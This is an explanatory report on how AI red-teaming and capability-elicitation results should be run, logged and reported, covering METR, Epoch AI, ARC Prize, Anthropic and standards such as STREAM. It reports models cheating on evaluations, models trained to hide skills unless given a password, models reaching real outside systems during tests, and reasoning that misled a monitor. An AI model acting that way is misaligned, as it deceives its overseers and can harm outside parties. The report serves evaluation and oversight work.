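Replay is still worth doing. A successful replay proves that a known failure remains, regardless of the statistics. Replay also takes much less computing than a new search, about eight minutes compared with about four hours in the Gemma study. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest keeping successful attacks and replaying them on each new version, as programmers rerun old tests to check that a fixed bug hasn't returned. However, developers may train on the saved attacks. The replay rate then approaches zero and stays there, and it measures only the model's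 resistance to those particular attacks.

A fresh search comes closer than a replay of saved attacks to what a real attacker would do, but its result depends on the attacker model, the budget and the judge, which all tend to change between releases. If saved attacks still work on the new version but a fresh search finds almost nothing, the search was too weak, because it missed failures that the replay found.

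Real attackers also have the old attacks and will try them before inventing new ones. A tester can imitate this by starting the search from the archive, as REPRO does. With enough budget to try every saved attack first, this search will generally find at least as much as a replay. But it makes versions harder to compare, because the archive grows with every release and later models are tested against a better-equipped attacker. A search that starts from nothing treats both versions alike but leaves out part of what an attacker knows. The tester can run both searches on the new version and report the results separately, using the search from nothing to compare versions and the search from the archive to estimate the risk the new version faces now.

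## What must be reported for a capability elicitation result to be comparable?

Capability elicitation is an adaptive search like red-teaming, so its results also depend on the search budget, the stopping rule and the judge. But while an attacker may need only one failure, an elicitation team is looking for the limit of what the model can do, and no search can prove that it has reached that limit. If a model solves 40% of a set of programming tasks, a better prompt might bring it to 55%, so 40% is a lower bound on the model's ability, obtained with one particular set-up. The score can also be too high if the evaluator tunes the prompt on the tasks used for the final score, or counts a task as solved when the model only found a way around it.

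Elicitation settings can matter as much as the model. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2025, cites research indicating that elicitation can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times more compute. The table lists the main settings. Several also appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that includes AISI.

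| Setting | How it changes the score | What a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold and tools | They decide what the model can do and what it remembers between steps | Software version, tools, internet access, and what carries over from step to step |
| Limit on tokens, money or time | Longer runs usually solve more | The limit, how the evaluator metered it, and whether the model could see it |
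| Attempts | The best of several attempts beats a single one | Number per task and the rule for combining them |
| Reasoning effort | It sets how much a model works through before it answers | The setting behind each score |
| Fine-tuning | It can bring out skills that prompts miss | Training data and amount, or that there was none |
| Refusals and safeguards | A refused task usually counts as a failure | Whether safeguards were on, and how many tasks the model refused |
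| Provider | Providers may serve one model with different context lengths or numerical precision | The provider and any known serving details |

When refusals count as failures, a model's score reflects its willingness as well as its ability. If a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and solves 45 of the other 60, it scores 45%, but it might score anywhere from 45% to 85% if it attempted all 100.

A report needs to state whether a low score came from prompting alone or followed fine-tuning, because prompting alone may not reveal everything a model can do. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide a capability unless the user gave a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Fine-tuning worked best, and on models with an extra layer of protection called circuit-breaking, only fine-tuning and training against refusals worked. Ordinary models may behave differently, since these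 were deliberately trained to hide their skills. Still, a low score from prompting alone is weaker evidence of inability than a low score after fine-tuning.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same data.

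| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on its standard scaffold.

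Suppose a model attempts one task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four attempts at cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts. Without cheating, the model might have solved anywhere from none to all of the four, so its honest success rate lies between 30% and 70%. The 50% figure is right only if the model cheats as often on attempts it could have solved as on those it couldn't. That assumption is doubtful, because a model may be more likely to cheat when it is stuck. Abandoned searches raise the same problem.

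Discarding also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain an interval whose upper end is almost six years of full-time work. The intervals don't account for the choice of scoring rule, so an estimate of over 270 hours under one rule can lie far outside the interval of 5 to 40 hours under another.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that a reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would place Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure alone would put it far ahead of both. METR considers none of the three measurements robust, and 270 hours is well beyond the range where it trusts its tasks. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared.

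METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Another evaluator with a stricter prompt might see less cheating and get a longer horizon under the same rule. The prompts, the number of attempts flagged as cheating, and the method used to flag them must therefore be reported with the horizon. METR had access to the final version of Sol and to a "railfree" one, presumably without some of its safeguards, but doesn't say which version produced the estimates.

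### Two Erdős problems or five

Mathematical results can be judged with little doubt, so the effect of the budget is easier to see. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The benchmark belongs to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A model solves a conjecture by proving or disproving it in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof.

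Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with the same scaffold and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra alone, using larger budgets and varying the scaffold. Across all attempts, Astra solved five.

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
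| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that the extra attempts "are not a FrontierMath Erdős score" because the budgets, the scaffold and the number of attempts varied. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

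Reporting only two of 68 would omit how much the result depends on the limit, since no solution to the other three problems cost less than $300. Reporting only five of 68 would omit that the budget was eleven times as large, and would be unfair to the other four models, which got no extra attempts. Astra may also be able to solve more than five. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems, about three each. Three failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 63% per attempt, so a few more runs could well solve one of them.

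The software also enforced the fixed budget using the wrong prices. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and counted only solutions that came in under $300. This excluded problem 1, which Astra had disproved in the benchmark run for $405.

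The correction is reasonable but incomplete, as they acknowledge, because Astra was shown a running total of its spending. That total read about $160 when actual spending had reached $300, and Astra might have worked differently if it had shown how little money was left. The $20,000 figure also seems to be what the run would have cost with the limit applied correctly. If nearly all the failed attempts ran to the metered limit, the actual cost was more than $35,000.

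More attempts help even when the budget per attempt stays the same. On a different set of 48 difficult problems, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six in OpenAI's web app and six through Epoch AI's own scaffold, for a total of eight distinct problems. An evaluator could report 13% for either run or 17% for both combined. Because the scaffold changed between the runs, nobody can tell how much of the difference in which problems it solved was due to chance.

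By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists separately the solutions from the benchmark runs, from Epoch AI's other attempts, and from elsewhere, including many that OpenAI released in October. The outside solutions show that those problems can be solved, but they don't give a success rate.

### Two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

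ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, made by the ARC Prize Foundation. A model must work out the rules by playing, and it scores higher if it uses fewer moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two scaffolds. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its models.

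| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

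The opening of OpenAI's launch page gives Astra's score as 99.9% without mentioning a harness. Many news reports compared that figure with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, points out that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is still a very large gain, but it is well short of a perfect score.

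The 99.9% is the best of six results. The other adapter results range from 96.7% to 98.6%, and ARC Prize's post gives no error ranges, so high effort probably isn't better than maximum effort. At maximum effort, the two harnesses give 62.7% and 98.6%.

Reporting only the 62.7% would also mislead, because it understates what OpenAI's customers can get from the model. OpenAI had already made this argument about Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

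OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation is plausible because it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's results for Astra also support it. The 38.3% still can't be compared with Astra's score, because the two come from different sets of games and ARC Prize's post gives no adapter score for Sol on the semi-private games. ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both harnesses and label each one.

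ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and run its own programs. Astra built maze solvers and planners for particular games. ARC Prize cautions that these results describe the model and its tools together, and that the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

### AISI's protocol and the separation of tuning from testing

The three cases show what happens when the settings differ. An evaluator also has to choose the settings, and AISI's protocol of 2025 covers that stage. AISI drew it up after finding that elicitation methods were often inconsistent and carried over poorly between models and tasks. Its checklist asks researchers to:

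- set a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a small pilot study first;
- keep information about the test tasks from leaking into the tuning;
- report techniques that failed as well as those that worked;
- fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help.

AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation, such as some aspects of prompt writing, as evolving norms, so two teams that follow the checklist could still get different scores from the same model.

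The International Network's guidance, which refers to AISI's protocol, asks evaluators to divide the tasks into three groups that don't overlap. They explore with usually two to five tasks, adjust prompts and settings on 70–80% of the tasks, and use the remaining 20–30% once for the final score. This prevents the selection bias that comes from reporting the best prompt's score on the tasks used to choose it. The guidance also asks evaluators to record every change, the reason for it and its effect, including settings they later dropped.

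The split makes the final score noisier. If 25 of 100 tasks are in the final set and the true success rate is 50%, the final score has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, which could easily hide an improvement of eight points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a small benchmark would do better to collect more tasks than to follow the percentages exactly.

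### Crediting a gain to a technique

An evaluator can credit a gain to a technique by testing the model with and without it, on the same held-out tasks and with the same budget. METR (2024) did this with a series of six GPT-4 agents. The weakest used the raw pretrained model in a simple scaffold. The next two used OpenAI's released versions from March and June 2023. For the last three, METR changed its scaffold, first switching to OpenAI's chat format, then expanding the set of tools, and finally adding a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at every step.

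METR ran the agents on 195 tasks that it had not used to develop them, with up to 500,000 tokens per task. OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR's changes to the scaffold raised it to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

Whether a technique seems to help can depend on the baseline. Two publicly available agents, running the same model, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold. A team that had started from one of those agents would have credited much of its own scaffold's gain to better tools, when that gain only made up for the weak baseline. METR also acknowledges some bias in its tasks, because it kept certain kinds only after another GPT-4 agent had solved at least one task of that kind, which may have exaggerated the differences.

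METR took its steps in one order, but when settings affect each other, the order changes how much of the gain is credited to each. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, moving from no reasoning on the Standard harness to maximum reasoning on the adapter raised Astra's score by 63.4 points. If the evaluator raises the reasoning effort first, reasoning gets credit for 27.5 points and the harness for 35.9. If the evaluator changes the harness first, reasoning gets 1.9 points and the harness 61.5. Both calculations are correct, and a report that gives all four scores lets readers do both. A single "gain from reasoning" leaves out which harness it was measured on.

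METR did its study to support its older example protocol for evaluating agents. That protocol suggests adding a safety margin to the measured result, because the developer may improve the model before the next evaluation, or outsiders who steal the weights may elicit more capability from it. The study suggested that the margin could be modest for a model already competently trained as an agent, although METR called the results inconclusive. METR had only limited fine-tuning access, and both the models and the techniques are now old.

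No single document seems to have replaced METR's protocol. The International Network's July 2026 guidance covers many of the same topics for tests that software can score, but it leaves out agent evaluations. For those, it still refers readers to METR's protocol and to newer work by NIST and academic groups.

### What academic papers leave out

METR, Epoch AI and ARC Prize publish enough about their settings for outsiders to notice these problems, but academic papers often don't. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026, revised September 2026) audits papers that test language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education.

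The study searched OpenAlex, an index of academic work, for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. The search returned 112,303 records, and a language model identified 18,574 that met the study's criteria. For each paper, the study compared the best model tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability on which GPT-5 scores 150.

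The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the strongest available, and the gap grew by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The 10.45 figure is probably too high, because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the testing date for most of the 12,668 papers it covers. If they placed a test too late, they compared the tested model with models that didn't exist at the time. Among the 746 papers that stated the date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful than average, so the true figure could lie in between.

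The findings about missing settings don't depend on those estimates. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of the evaluation. Of 524 such papers on models with a reasoning mode, 111 (21.2%) disclosed whether it was on. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score on the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending only on reasoning effort, so readers of the other 413 papers lack a fact that could change the conclusion. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

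These figures come from a language model's reading of the papers. Gringras and Salahshoor couldn't have people code the whole collection, so they compared several models' readings of 150 papers. They didn't rerun any of the studies and don't claim to know how many conclusions a newer model or better settings would reverse.

They illustrate how small handicaps might add up. If nine settings each leave a model with 95% of its performance, all nine together leave it with 63%. As they note, this assumes that the settings act independently, which Astra's results show can be far from true. Their remedy is VERSIO-AI, a 13-item reporting checklist that includes the exact model version, evaluation date, reasoning mode, tools and scaffold. The list would let readers judge how far a result applies, but not whether the evaluators tried hard enough to bring out the model's best performance.

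### Equal elicitation or best elicitation

An evaluator can give every model the same prompts, scaffold and budget (equal elicitation), or look for whatever gets the best performance from each (best elicitation). Equal elicitation shows which model does better under the chosen conditions, which is useful to a company choosing a model for its existing software or to anyone tracking progress over time. Best elicitation shows what a model can do if somebody works hard at it. A government that wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs best elicitation, because an attacker will look for the prompts that work best on that model.

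Equal conditions can still favour some models. A harness that discards private reasoning does more harm to a model trained to rely on it. An equal spending limit can also favour the model with cheaper tokens. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's, so a $300 limit buys Astra about half as many. Equal token limits and equal time limits would each have been a different test.

Best-elicitation results depend on how much effort went into each model. METR spent most of its effort on the GPT-4 agents and largely reused the same techniques for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it warns that this may have exaggerated the gap between the two models. Developers face a stronger temptation to favor one model, since they can tune their own for weeks and run a rival's on default settings. A ranking based on best elicitation is fair only if each model gets a similar amount of tuning and the report states the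 hours spent.

AISI's protocol suggests a way to define "best" more precisely. The evaluator can match the elicitation to an attacker with a stated level of skill, knowledge and computing power. An amateur with a consumer account can improve prompts and try repeatedly, while a well-funded group with stolen weights can also fine-tune the model and remove its refusals. Reporting a score for each attacker is more useful than reporting a single undefined ceiling.

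The Network's guidance is that evaluators should mark every model's answers by the same criteria, whichever aim they choose. Only the method of producing the answers should vary with the aim. An evaluator with the resources for two sets of runs can report results for both the common set-up and the best set-up found for each model, along with the effort spent finding it. If model A beats model B under both, the choice of aim does not affect their ranking. If the order reverses, the customer with existing software and the government worried about cyberattacks should draw opposite conclusions about the two models.

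## What should the record of a search contain, and who should see it?

An evaluator who reports scores for both a common set-up and the best set-up found for each model must still decide which records of the runs to keep. In an appendix to their October 2026 paper, Nguyen and colleagues list what another researcher would need to check the numbers in a jailbreak study and repeat the work. They haven't tested the list by giving such a record to a second team, and their own study falls short of it because it documents no saved attempt histories.

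### A worked record

The table fills in their list for an invented search, in which a tester tries to extract fifty secrets from the hotel's booking assistant.

| Field | Value | Reason for recording it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and success criterion | 50 numbered secrets; a secret counts as found if the judge accepts at least one reply | Readers need to know what the percentage is a share of |
| Target version and date | Model H-2 through its provider's API, hotel instructions version 14, temperature 0.7, 5–8 October 2026; numerical precision not disclosed | The same name may stand for a different model next month |
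| Safeguards | Reply filter on; account suspension off | A filter can block an attack that works on the model itself |
| Access | The attacker model sees only the replies, as a guest would | More access usually makes an attack easier |
| Attacker model and prompt | Open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, weights saved; full instructions, tuned for two days on ten other secrets | Another attacker would give another rate |
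| Seeds | 101 to 104, one per run | They repeat the program's random choices, though not the target's replies |
| Budget allowed | 10 target replies per secret, 500 per run | The rate depends on it |
| Budget used, run 1 | 383 target replies, 383 attacker calls, 383 judge calls | Early successes make the real effort smaller than the limit |
| Stopping rule | First accepted reply or ten replies, fixed on 2 October | Nobody could stop when the results looked good |
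| Judge | Model J-1, temperature 0, full instructions; it both steers the search and gives the final score | Readers can see the shared role and allow for it |
| Complete runs | Four, which found 20, 16, 19 and 17 secrets | The spread is visible, and nobody picked the best run |
| Failed calls, run 1 | 11 timeouts, resent and not counted as attempts; 2 unreadable verdicts, settled by a person | Counting them as refusals would lower the rate |
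| Matched baseline | The plain request, ten times per secret with the same settings, found 9 secrets | It separates the method's effect from the effect of asking often |
| Attempts | Every prompt, reply, verdict and running token count, in order | Other people can recalculate the results |

The entry "not disclosed" is deliberate. A blank could also mean that the tester used a default or forgot to write the value down.

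The last row takes up nearly all the space. For the staff discount code, it might contain these entries, with the full text of each prompt and reply attached:

| Request | Attempt | What came back | Verdict | Target tokens so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A refusal that mentions the code is for staff | Failure | 400 |
| 2 | Not counted | Nothing (timeout) | None | 400 |
| 3 | 2 | A refusal that adds that the code changes monthly | Failure | 900 |
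| 4 | 3 | A code | Success, so the search ends | 1,500 |

A summary would reduce all this to "found, three attempts".

### What attempt-level logs allow that summaries don't

Anyone with the saved replies can score them again with a better judge. Suppose the hotel later runs a program that looks for the exact secrets and finds that three of the twenty successes in run 1 were codes the assistant had made up. Those three searches had stopped with attempts unused and might have succeeded later, so the corrected success rate lies somewhere between 34% and 40%. A more lenient judge, which accepts everything the first judge accepted and some other replies too, leaves no such uncertainty because the log already contains every attempt it needs.

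Readers can also use the log to calculate the success rate at any smaller budget. In run 1, the search found 4 secrets on the first attempt, 14 within five attempts and 20 within ten, so the rates are 8%, 28% and 40%. This works only if the search did not depend on the attempt limit. An attacker model told it has ten attempts may plan differently from one told it has five.

When attempts are independent, as they often are in capability tests, the same log can be used to compute other statistics. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) uses the chance that an agent succeeds on all five attempts, which matters to a company that needs a reliable agent. For c successes in n stored attempts, the estimate is C(c, 5) / C(n, 5). An agent that solves a task in eight of ten attempts scores 22% on this measure and 100% on best-of-5.

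Logs can also reveal that the test itself was faulty. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, which simulates airline customer service. They began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, read the logs, and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine tasks, the expected answer contradicted the policy the agents had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the average five-out-of-five rate rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

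They describe this as capability that the benchmark had hidden. The errors are credible, since they checked each one by hand and another team had already found many of the same problems. The size of the hidden capability is less certain. The two averages imply a success rate of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, and removing tasks that agents almost always fail always raises the average. The faulty tasks might have been harder than the others even without the errors, so only a test on repaired versions would show how well agents can do them.

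Other faults were found in the same way. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that an agent included in τ-Bench's official code had real benchmark tasks among the examples in its prompt. The team discovered this only after finishing its runs and dropped the agent from the analysis. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, mention a safety benchmark whose error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the models that they were in a test. Researchers noticed this only later.

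### Anthropic's review of its saved runs

The largest published example comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched the transcripts of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs for signs of internet access. The prompts had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open in some environments built by an outside partner, and neither Anthropic nor the partner had noticed. The review found six runs, across three incidents, in which a model had reached real systems outside the test. The earliest run was in April.

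The review started on 23 July, and Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the next day. Without saved transcripts, it would have had to rerun the tests, and the new runs might not have followed the same path. A list of the challenges each model had solved would not have revealed the open connection.

The first search was incomplete, however. Anthropic reports in a follow-up that the AI agents it relied on to search the transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR, and found a fourth incident dating from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no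 others of similar or greater severity. That is good evidence about incidents that leave a web address in the log, but weaker evidence about others.

Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the logs. In July, it largely accepted the models' written reasoning, which treated the outside systems as part of a simulation. After a longer analysis, it concluded that this reasoning was biased and that its own claims about what the models believed had been too strong. It also tested a type of automatic monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and found that it would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. Anyone who scans transcripts therefore needs to check what a model did as well as how it explained its actions.

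Saved transcripts also allow partial reruns. In one incident, a model concluded that it was dealing with a real system and stopped on its own. When Anthropic restarted it from various points in the transcript, it continued in most cases, so it may have stopped by luck. Such a test needs the original checkpoint as well as the log.

### Formats and tools

Evaluators can use an existing log format. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source software for running evaluations, writes a log for every task. The log, described in UK AISI's *Log Files*, contains the model and its settings; the input, output and score of each sample; the tokens used; and any errors. A command extracts the configuration of a finished run so that someone else can rerun it. If an evaluator corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old score and records the editor's name and reason.

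By default, Inspect saves the raw requests and replies exchanged with a provider only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. This is enough to check the format at the start of an adaptive search, but not to catch a change halfway through. An evaluator can set an option to save every call. When an evaluator retries an interrupted run, Inspect writes a new log and leaves the old one in place, so a complete record of failed calls includes both files.

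Shared formats make results from different programs comparable. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format for results, with converters from Inspect and two other evaluation programs, and an optional file for individual prompts and replies. Its public collection covers 22,235 models. Each run gets its own identifier, so two conflicting results for the same model can both stay in the collection. Once the project accepts a record, nobody can alter it, and corrections go in separately.

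The collection also shows how little evaluators usually record. Averaged across its 31 reporting formats, 23% of results include the temperature and 27% identify the service that ran the model. When each result is weighted equally instead, the service is missing or unknown for 98% of them. A common format makes missing values visible, but it can't recover values that nobody recorded.

The format is also limited for adaptive searches because it works best for tests of a single model. Batzner and colleagues say that it only partly supports settings with several. The hotel search has a target, an attacker and a judge, each with its own version, settings and instructions. Until the format has fields for all three, a tester can put the extra details in its section for additional information, but other people's programs won't be able to interpret them. OpenEval, another shared collection, organises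 its data around single test items, so an adaptive search, whose prompts differ from run to run, may fit it even less well.

Other tools search the logs for problems. According to UK AISI's *Analysis*, Inspect's scanning tools can look for misconfigured environments, refusals, and signs of evaluation awareness. Docent, a similar tool from the research lab Transluce, can import Inspect's logs. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) sorts benchmark flaws by whether transcripts can reveal them. Flaws that transcripts can reveal include agents getting access to the correct answers and agents passing by listing every possible answer.

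Simple keyword searches of transcripts are often not enough. Dubois and colleagues investigated surprisingly low scores on a set of security challenges and found that models were refusing some of the steps. Searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "not able" found a few refusals but missed many others because the models worded them differently. A language model can classify transcripts by meaning instead, but its labels, like any judge's, need checking against human ones.

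### Storage, reading and privacy

Each request repeats the whole conversation so far, so after 100 turns of 500 tokens, a log that stores every request in full contains about 2.5 million tokens, although the conversation is only 50,000 tokens long. Recent versions of Inspect store repeated messages once and compress the result. UK AISI reports that this makes logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller, and logs of longer tasks smaller still by a wide margin. Most teams can therefore store full logs at modest cost.

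Reading the logs costs more. Anthropic's mechanical first pass narrowed the wider search to about 2% of the transcripts before a model read any. A tester with a small budget can do something similar by reading a random sample plus the runs that ended in errors or succeeded unusually fast.

Logs also contain things nobody meant to publish. The hotel's log includes working discount codes, the assistant's private instructions, and perhaps details of real guests. Dubois and colleagues advise removing personal information before analysis. They also suggest removing incomplete runs, but in an adaptive search those runs are part of the evidence, so the tester should remove them only from a working copy.

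When redacting the record, the tester should consistently replace the real discount code with one label and invented codes with another, so that a reader can still check the judge's verdicts. If every code is blacked out, the reader can't tell a leaked code from an invented one.

### The conflict between checking and safety

A complete log of a successful search contains working attacks that anyone who reads it can use on other systems. Even if nobody misuses them, publishing the attacks can ruin them as a test, because developers can train on them or block them one at a time.

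JailbreakBench publishes its attack prompts so that anyone can replay them, while MLCommons withholds even the names of the attacks in its benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues expect developers to object that releasing logs could reveal trade secrets, compromise privacy, and let future models learn the answers. They propose anonymised logs and restricted access for independent evaluators, and call for common protocols.

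The table compares the main options by what they allow an outsider to verify.

| Arrangement | What an outsider can verify | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Verdicts, counts and budget curves; whether the attacks still work | That the tester didn't leave out other runs |
| Redacted log (verdicts and counts, but no prompts or replies) | The arithmetic, the budget curve and the stopping rule | That the verdicts are right |
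| Graded access (approved reviewers see more than the public) | Reviewers can verify as much as with full publication; the public can only read their findings | The reviewers' skill and independence |
| Hash published in advance | That the plan or log hasn't changed since publication | That the plan or log was accurate at that time |
| Rerun by a trusted third party | That the search gives a similar rate in other hands | The third party |

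Readers of a redacted record can still recalculate the success rate at every budget from the verdicts alone, which contain no attack text. But they can't tell whether a "success" was a real discount code or an invented one, which a new judge would determine.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is an example of graded access. Anthropic made one transcript public and withheld others to protect the organisations affected. METR gets wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. The public can check Anthropic's reading of the released transcript but depends on METR for the others. The arrangement was useful even before METR reported anything, because Anthropic found the missed runs while preparing the material.

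A tester whose goals have to stay secret can still pre-register a search by publishing a cryptographic hash of the plan. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The hotel tester could publish the hash of the search plan on 2 October and the plan itself a year later. Anyone could then recompute the hash and confirm that the goals, budget and stopping rule hadn't changed after the results came in.

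If the hashed text is just a four-digit code, anyone can hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the match, so the tester should add a long random string before hashing and keep it for the later disclosure. A tester could hash ten plans and later reveal only the one that fits the results. Publishing all the hashes in one place, with a statement of how many searches they cover, makes this much harder to hide.

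A tester can also commit to a whole log and reveal only parts of it. The tester hashes each attempt, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. Only that hash has to be public. To prove that an attempt belongs to the 383 in run 1, the tester shows the attempt and nine hashes. An auditor can then ask for 20 attempts at random. If a tenth of the attempts have the wrong verdict, the sample will include at least one of them about 88% of the time. The other 363 stay secret. However, the auditor can't discover attempts that the tester left out before hashing.

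Only a rerun tests whether the search gives a similar rate again. The third party needs the program, the attacker model, the judge and, above all, the same target with the same safeguards, which the provider may already have replaced. If the rerun finds 18 secrets on average, outsiders have good reason to believe the original rate without seeing the attacks. But a rerun with the same judge repeats its mistakes, so the third party should also label a sample of replies by hand.

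For the hotel search, the tester could publish the worked record, the verdicts, and a hash of the full log. The hotel and its model provider would immediately get a random half of the working attacks so that they could fix the problem, and the other half would be held back to test the next version. A third party would hold the complete log, including the withheld attacks. Once the hotel retires the assistant and changes the codes, much of the reason for secrecy disappears, though any attacks that still work on other assistants would have to stay private for longer.

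## What do standards and laws ask evaluators to document?

Most of the documents on what evaluators should record are voluntary, and most cover fixed test suites. The most detailed one covers a single kind of fixed test.

### STREAM's 28 criteria

AI companies usually publish a model report, also called a system card, with each major model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary standard for what these reports should say about benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the policy institute GovAI and Stanford wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

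A reviewer gives each criterion one point if the report meets it fully, half a point if it meets only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. The table lists the criteria that matter most for comparing searches.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the evaluators tested, and whether one was the released version | If they tested only other versions, an estimate of the difference in capability |
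| Safeguards | Which were active, and whether anyone tried to get around them | How hard they tried, for example in hours, and how far refusals affected the test |
| Elicitation | Prompts, sampling strategy (such as best-of-K), tools, scaffold | Detailed methods, limits on tokens or time, sampling parameters, any fine-tuning data |
| Judge model | The base model and a short account of its instructions | Any modifications, an example prompt, and how the evaluators combined several verdicts |
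| Validation of the judge | Whether they compared it with people, with another judge or with neither | A statistic for agreement, or a reason for not checking |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Other test conditions | Results under different safeguards or tools, or a statement that nobody tried any | Summary statistics, or a reason for not trying |

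Token or time limits appear only in the full-credit column, so a report can earn half a point for elicitation without stating them. The Erdős results showed how much a score can depend on these limits.

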